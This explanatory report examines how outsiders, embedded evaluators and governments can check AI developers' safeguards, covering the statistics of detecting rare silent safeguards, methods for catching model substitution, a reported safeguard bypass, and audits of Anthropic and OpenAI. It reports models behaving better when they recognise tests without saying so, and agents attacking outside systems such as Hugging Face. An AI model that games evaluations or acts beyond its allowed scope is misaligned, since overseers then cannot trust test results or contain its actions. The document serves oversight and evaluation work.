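Fable 5's safeguards changed often enough in its first two months to make such a record valuable. For example, if 40 of a tester's 100 health questions had fallen back in July, the 85% cut in biology fallbacks that Anthropic reported in August would have reduced that number to about six. An outsider with a fixed set of questions could have checked the claim in an afternoon, at least for that kind of question.

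### Why a rare, silent safeguard escapes the test

Anthropic expected Fable 5's silent safeguard to affect 0.03% of traffic. A tester who could draw requests at random from all of that traffic would need about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one the safeguard affected, because the chance of missing it *n* times in a row is 0.9997ⁿ.

If the safeguard came with a visible notice, a tester could settle the matter through a tedious search. Without a notice, the tester would trigger the safeguard about three times in roughly 10,000 tasks and probably not know it. If the full model solved 80% of tasks and the weakened one 60%, those three cases would add an average of 0.6 failures to about 2,000 ordinary ones.

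A single tester can't sample everyone's traffic. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organizations, in line with Anthropic's estimate, and those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect 30% of their requests and none of anyone else's. A tester who sent 10,000 everyday questions might have no chance of encountering it.

Targeted requests are much more efficient. A tester could write tasks in the restricted field, such as building a system to train a large model, and measure how often the answers work. Telling an 80% success rate from a 60% one takes a tester as many tries as it would take an attacker, roughly 80 with each model. The exact number for each group is:

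*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 82

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and 0.7 is the average of the two success rates. The whole test takes 164 trials, which a university group or a newspaper could afford.

But one of the two groups has to come from the unweakened model, which an outsider doesn't have. If the safeguard affects all of the tester's targeted requests, the tester sees only a success rate of about 60%. Anthropic may have weakened the answers, or the tasks may be hard enough that the full model would also solve only 60% of them. More trials would measure the rate more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

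Every available substitute for the missing comparison group is imperfect. Another company's model has different strengths. The tester's own earlier results would help if the developer had added the safeguard after launch, but Fable 5 launched with it. The developer could publish the full model's score on the same tasks, but the test would then depend on the company being examined.

A tester could also compare the gap between Fable 5's scores on unrestricted and restricted tasks with the same gap for Opus 4.8, an older model. Suppose Fable 5 solves 80% of unrestricted programming tasks and 60% of restricted ones, while Opus 4.8 solves 55% of both. That pattern would be suspicious, because the older model's equal scores suggest that the two sets are equally hard. Detecting it with the same reliability would take about 176 trials in each of the four groups, or roughly 700 in total. Even then,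 Fable 5 might just have improved less on the restricted tasks.

### Checking which model is answering

Researchers have studied the closely related question of whether a provider serves the model it advertises. A provider can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model, and a customer who sees only text may not notice.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to detect when a provider substitutes a different model. Software that recognizes a model's writing style did no better than chance at telling a model from a copy stored with less precise numbers, which is cheaper to run. Asking the models to identify themselves revealed their general family at best, and a hidden instruction could often make them give a false name. The study also describes how a provider could recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the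 real model, which gives testers another reason to write their own.

Other methods look for changes over time. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model). They recorded the log probabilities, the model's numerical scores for possible next tokens, and looked for shifts in the averages. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned these scores. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Two providers replied to the researchers' questions but declined to give details.

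In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a later method that needs only a model's text output. They searched for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first words, so that even a tiny change to the model makes one word clearly more likely. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched the provider Together AI's public notice that it had replaced one Mistral model with another. That match is good evidence that the method works, but most of the other changes remain unexplained.

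A provider that substitutes another model for only some requests is harder to catch. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) run their own copy of the advertised model and calculate how surprising each of the provider's answers would be if that model had written it. They adjust for settings that make all the answers more or less predictable, then count the answers that are still very surprising. With 200 requests and one in ten going to a substitute, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test setups. It wrongly flagged honest providers in at most 6.9% of audits.

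*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a tool that estimates what fraction of requests a gateway sends to another model. In one setting, though, the tool almost never detected an older release of the same model, even when that release answered a quarter of the requests. It also flagged, in most audits, a provider that openly adds its own instructions to every request, so a positive result still needs an explanation.

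*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited 24 endpoints from three services that claim to resell access to models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Eleven of the 24 failed an identity check based on the models' characteristic answers. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. According to the paper, a failed check supports the suspicion that a reseller substituted another model, but doesn't prove which model answered or that the seller meant to deceive. These results are a reason to test a product through its developer's own service, since a reseller may have added or removed safeguards.

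These methods would have had little chance of finding Fable 5's silent safeguard. A one-letter prompt would not trigger a restriction on AI development, so an hourly alarm would not go off. *API-TAIL* needs the weights of the advertised model, which Anthropic doesn't release. The lowest substitution rate in its tests was also 5%, more than 160 times the 0.03% that Anthropic estimated. The methods are better suited to catching changes that affect all of a product's traffic, including changes the developer forgot to announce.

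### How strong Fable 5's safeguards are

An ordinary tester can measure how often a safeguard blocks harmless work, but shouldn't try to find out how much harmful work gets through. That evidence comes from people who attack the safeguards with the developer's permission.

At the launch, Anthropic reported that outside participants in its bounty program had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one. Other outside groups had not found one for long hacking tasks, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief test. Another partner tested Fable 5 on single requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none of the harmful ones. According to Anthropic, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested both the original and the strengthened safeguards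 and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Several independent groups found the safeguards hard to break, which is better evidence than the company's own tests. But Anthropic chose which results to put in its announcement, and a determined state could easily exceed 1,000 hours of effort, since 25 people working full time would reach that in a week.

The bypass that Amazon's researchers found is consistent with these results, because it unlocked a narrow behavior rather than a whole class of them. It shows that a product with no universal jailbreak can still have narrower ones.

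### When the model recognizes a test

A model may behave better when a conversation looks like a test than it would with a real user. This is mainly a problem for refusals that depend on the model's own judgment. It matters little when a separate classifier makes the decision, as with Fable 5's visible fallback, because the classifier responds to the content of the conversation.

Suppose a hypothetical model refuses 95% of improper requests when it suspects a test and 80% when it doesn't, and that it suspects a test in half of the tester's requests. The tester would measure a refusal rate of 87.5%, while the rate for real users would be closer to 80%. Sending more requests would not remove the error, because the model would suspect a test just as often.

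Anthropic's measurements suggest that this is a concern for current models. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports "significant" rates of the model recognizing tests or reasoning about being graded. It also found that the model doesn't always mention this in its written reasoning, so a tester can't rule it out by reading the transcript. The model's awareness of being graded increased during training and was lower in deployment settings, a pattern that would make test results misleading.

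Anthropic can look inside the model for signs of awareness that it is being tested, and suppress them to see whether the behavior changes. A tester with an ordinary account can only make the requests look less like a test. Questions from the tester's own past work, with their usual context and untidy wording, are better for this than a list of near-identical questions sent in one evening.

### What an ordinary account can't reach

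Even if a product passes every check made from a public account, outsiders learn nothing about internal use or tests run with reduced safeguards. They also learn little about monitoring, because harmless requests can't show whether anybody would notice a harmful one, and deliberately sending harmful ones would be irresponsible.

Different customers also get different safeguards. For example, a member of the public can't see what Mythos 5 does for a vetted network defender. A tester could pose as another kind of customer to see these settings, but that would usually break the provider's rules. It is better to have real customers of each kind ask the model the same questions and share their records.

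Outside testers also can't determine a developer's motive. A tester could show that OpenAI's product had sent a harmless security question to GPT-5.2, but the log would look the same whether the company wanted to stop hackers or to save computing power.

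## Using inspectors and legal powers to see inside

An outside tester can't tell whether a company's internal monitor was running at a given time, but the company's records would usually show it. Outsiders need permission or a legal right to read those records. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with some of the access its staff have. Governments have also taken, or are seeking, powers that don't depend on a company's consent.

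### What inside access adds

A dated log can show which version of a classifier was on, how strictly it was set and which accounts were exempt. OpenAI told the public in August that its chain-of-thought monitors had not covered its hacking tests. An evaluator with access to the monitoring records could have noticed that gap in June, before the attack on Hugging Face.

Emails, drafts and interviews show how a company reached a decision. They could reveal whether any of OpenAI's experts disagreed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. They could also show when Anthropic first concluded that Claude Opus 4 might need stronger security, which would do much to answer Ryan Greenblatt's question about the rule that changed eight days before the launch.

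Evaluators working inside a developer can also study models that the public never gets. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do this work, but the facts support it, since most of the agents in that attack ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

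Developers had allowed some access of this kind before. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning.

### Four levels of assurance

An inspector's report can rest on anything from the company's word to evidence that rules out deception by the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell where a report falls in that range. The last column below applies the levels to the claim that a monitor was on during every internal test in July. The wording in that column is illustrative.

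| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor could say about the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, the best practice of January 2026 | Largely information from the company, mostly about a particular system | "The records we were shown fit the claim." |
| AAL-2, a near-term goal for the leading developers | More non-public information, fewer of the company's statements taken on trust, and a look at risks across the company | "We checked the monitoring records and questioned staff, and found no gap in the tests we know about." |
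| AAL-3, not yet feasible | Fewer assumptions still, across the company's systems and processes | "We established for ourselves which tests took place, and the monitor covered them." |
| AAL-4, not yet feasible | Enough evidence to rule out any deception that matters | "The company could not have hidden an important unmonitored test from us." |

An audit of decisions about when safety features are switched on depends heavily on whether the auditor has a complete list of the settings in which the model ran. An auditor can check every log it receives and still miss a test that nobody mentioned. Even honest auditors can't fully rule this out today.

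Brundage and colleagues also recommend that each finding list the conditions under which it holds and expire when one of them changes. For a safeguard, those conditions would include the model version, the classifier's settings and the list of exempt customers. A developer can change a classifier in minutes, so an accurate report may mislead readers within days.

Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who would carry out such audits, helped write the proposal. But it would also constrain their own organizations through measures such as disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" whose standards would need the government's final approval.

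### Who is inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise. Both companies have also pledged to work with independent evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. OpenAI announced narrower pilots with four organizations a month later.

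| Evaluator | Scope | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access, assessing the risks of Anthropic's models | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
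| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date, with a later assessment of its monitors agreed in principle | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
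| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal activity, to monitor and debug training | Goodfire will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

The financial arrangements are clearest for METR and Transluce. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, though it got free use of Anthropic's models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the nonprofit is also unpaid, with OpenAI covering computing, devices and workspace. Goodfire's position looks more commercial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares its role to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI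 had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, which counts in favor of its independence.

All of these arrangements are voluntary. The Apollo and Transluce pilots expire within months, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. Anthropic has described METR's access as ongoing, but it can presumably end that access. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

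### Do OpenAI's pilots meet its promise?

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the scopes are very narrow. Von Arx said only two of the four seem able to talk to staff, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with a pilot, but Altman had promised more than that.

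The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most here. Transluce will be able to examine at least one such model, but its readers will learn only about released ones. If OpenAI had imposed the same ban on everyone last summer, the public could have heard little about the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI must let one other body, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, see Transluce's unredacted findings. The Foundation is the nonprofit that oversees the company. The committee has used its power before. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested a delay of models, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). But the committee is part of OpenAI's own structure, and outsiders who can't see the full findings have to trust its response to them.

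Apollo Research accepted an unusual limit on publishing what OpenAI employees tell it. If an employee says that a monitor was off, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo proves it by other means. When OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) rightly treats this right to explain its own limits as essential, because readers then at least know that something is missing.

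Developers also have a sound reason to ask for some delay in publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Publishing a flaw in a classifier before it is fixed would help attackers. A delay with a fixed end would give the company time for repairs without letting it choose when bad news appears, as an open-ended delay would.

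### METR's findings on Anthropic's research speed

The best test so far of what inspection can achieve concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this speedup because models that rapidly improve their successors may lead to models too capable for the company's safeguards. The threshold is met if the pace of progress has doubled or Anthropic expects it to double.

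METR had already been checking this part of Anthropic's Risk Reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. For that review, it read five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. An outsider with only the published report would have had much less to object to. METR then issued an updated review in anticipation of changes to Anthropic's public text.

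Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the next report, which came in August. The public version described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

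METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. At that rate, a year of work produces as much progress as 23.6 months used to, compared with 24 months at exactly 2, and nobody can measure research finely enough to detect that difference. The public sentence was literally consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it made a close call look clear. METR judged that the report had understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Two months earlier, Anthropic had told readers that its judgment on the biology threshold was close.

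METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic intends as an early warning.

METR published its own estimate the same day. It had spent eleven weeks on it, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and had held around fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, scores on Anthropic's index of model ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup.

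Retellings tend to leave out that uncertainty. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year before. METR's claim covered only ability on well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. That range is too wide for measurement to show whether the company is above or below 2. Whether Anthropic has reached the threshold therefore depends on its forecasts and on which answer its rule requires when it is unsure.

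On November 10, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it was not relying on observations of current models. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had gone further, saying that on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

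The dates alone can't show that METR forced the admission. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report, so it presumably knew the findings before November 5. But it also had newer internal models and forecasts, and a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to be careful about what it tells investors. The reason Anthropic gave also differed from METR's main evidence, which concerned progress already made. In the announcement, Anthropic agrees with METR that the threshold now applies but doesn't concede that the August report was wrong.

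### What readers had to take on trust

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said the aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

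There is a serious reason for the redactions, since a detailed account of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up research could help less careful companies do the same, which is the danger METR was assessing. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and readers can't tell from the remaining text which motive led to a given redaction. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they can't check whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

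A second reviewer would help more than a longer public report. Another evaluator could read the same evidence and say whether it agreed, or a regulator could read the full text in confidence. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would get the evidence to people the company had not chosen, though they might not be able to interpret it.

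METR's rights have improved quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report from the internal version alone, under an older agreement that allowed Anthropic to veto the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. But readers knew this only because METR said so, and they would never have seen a review that Anthropic had blocked.

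### Short visits and friendly inspectors

Time is the most obvious limit on this work. Before the launch of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. The review was useful, but close to the first assurance level. Even the far deeper autumn assessment took only about 27 person-weeks.

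Independence is harder to measure. In September 2026, Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and an accountant with comparable personal ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in the same building as some of them.

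Within two months of the essay, METR said publicly that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up its research, which a captured evaluator would have been much less likely to do. But the objection about authority remains, because METR can publish a finding and can't make Anthropic act on it. METR also needs Anthropic's cooperation for its next report, and an evaluator in that position may soften its wording without changing its conclusions.

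When judging a single activation decision, the scope of an inspection can matter as much as the inspectors' independence. METR's November reports contain a great deal about the pace of Anthropic's research, but a customer can't use them to find out whether a particular classifier was on on a given day. Anyone who cites an inspection as proof that a safeguard was working should check that the inspectors looked at that safeguard.

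### Powers that don't need permission: the European Union

The European Commission can now demand information and access that METR has to negotiate for. Under the EU's AI Act, it can ask the provider of a general-purpose model for documents, evaluate the model directly or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. It has been able to enforce those demands since August 2, 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026), the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

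The summer's accidents gave the Commission a reason to use these powers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, October 2026). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Opening an investigation would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

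Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these tests, because it excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. On this view, a hacking test inside OpenAI is research, even if it goes badly wrong. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since a laboratory should be able to study a model without meeting all the duties of a seller.

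Other parts of the Act weaken the argument. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. The exclusion also doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions". That exception may not help the Commission much, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI didn't intend its agents to leave the laboratory.

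Whether each model had been released could matter more. About 5% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already a public product, and Anthropic had supplied Mythos 5 to selected customers before the model attacked outside systems. If those models were on the European market, it is hard to call the tests pre-release. The exclusion fits OpenAI's unreleased research model much better, and that model did most of the damage. If the lawyers are right, Europe's legal powers are weakest over unreleased models, which are also the ones the public knows least about.

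### What the pending American bills would add

Congress has not yet passed an equivalent law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

They differ in how much they would let officials see and decide:

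- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer's own framework might remain the main yardstick.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. An official would then review the safeguards before the launch, which is the point at which OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed over GPT-5.3-Codex.
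- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

The third proposal would help most in establishing whether a safeguard was on during internal use. Approval at launch does little about models that never launch. A resident government evaluator could examine those models, and the company could not end the arrangement after an awkward report. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so a government that wants to act sooner has to use powers written for other purposes.

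### When the US government overruled Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because Amazon's researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and obtained working attack code. Anthropic had judged the safeguards good enough for a public launch, and the government in effect replaced that judgment with its own. The company suspended both models for everyone.

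Anthropic replied that the bypass had added little danger, since weaker models could write the same code. It still trained a stricter classifier, and Fable 5 returned after 19 days. According to Anthropic, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation later agreed that even the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

If that account is right, officials probably overreacted to a narrow flaw. But they had to decide quickly, and on June 12 they could not have known how narrow it was. A government that waited for every test to finish would be taking the same risk that critics blame developers for taking.

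Government decisions can also be tested by comparing their purpose with their design. An export control keeps a product from foreigners, but an American criminal could have used the Amazon technique just as well. The choice suggests either that officials were mainly worried about foreign states or that export law was the quickest tool available. The suspension also took Mythos 5 away from network defenders who were using it to find flaws before attackers did. Users now have a stricter classifier that interrupts ordinary programming more often, so the government's intervention had a lasting drawback as well as a benefit.

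Later that month, the Trump administration asked OpenAI, rather than ordering it, to give GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before the public. OpenAI agreed, according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026). Altman told staff in a meeting, and the public learned of it from the press. An informal request is quicker and less disruptive than an order, but it leaves outsiders with no published standard, no stated reasons and nothing to challenge in court.

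Officials also have their own interests, and may want a national company to win, a political opponent to lose or a crisis to look well handled. They also make mistakes, as the UK AI Security Institute did in its July exercise. An assessor should therefore ask a government for the same information a developer should provide, which is the rule it applied, the evidence it had, and the condition for lifting the restriction.

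### Protection for staff who speak up

Inspectors and officials often need employees to tell them where to look, because employees know which alerts their managers ignored and which tests were left off the list. Employees who speak up risk their jobs, and at AI companies they may also risk valuable shares. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's equity this way and dropped the terms.

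California's SB 53 forbids AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the authorities or to a manager with power to investigate. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the person who made the report every month on their response. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who notices by chance that a monitor is off may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report a suspected violation of law, so it may be little help if leaving the monitor off was dangerous but legal.

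European whistleblower protection is broader. The AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, and the directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. This protection also depends on a breach of the law, so the dispute over the research exclusion could determine whether someone who reports an unsafe internal test is protected.

Embedded evaluators could give worried staff another person to talk to, but OpenAI's terms make this difficult. NPR reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. That helps evaluators who already know whom to ask, but is of little use to an employee who wants to report a missing safeguard without being identified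 to the company.

A report from staff still needs checking, because an employee may know only part of what happened or have a grievance. The most useful reports give a date, a system and the name of a log, so that an inspector with access can confirm them without relying on the employee's word.
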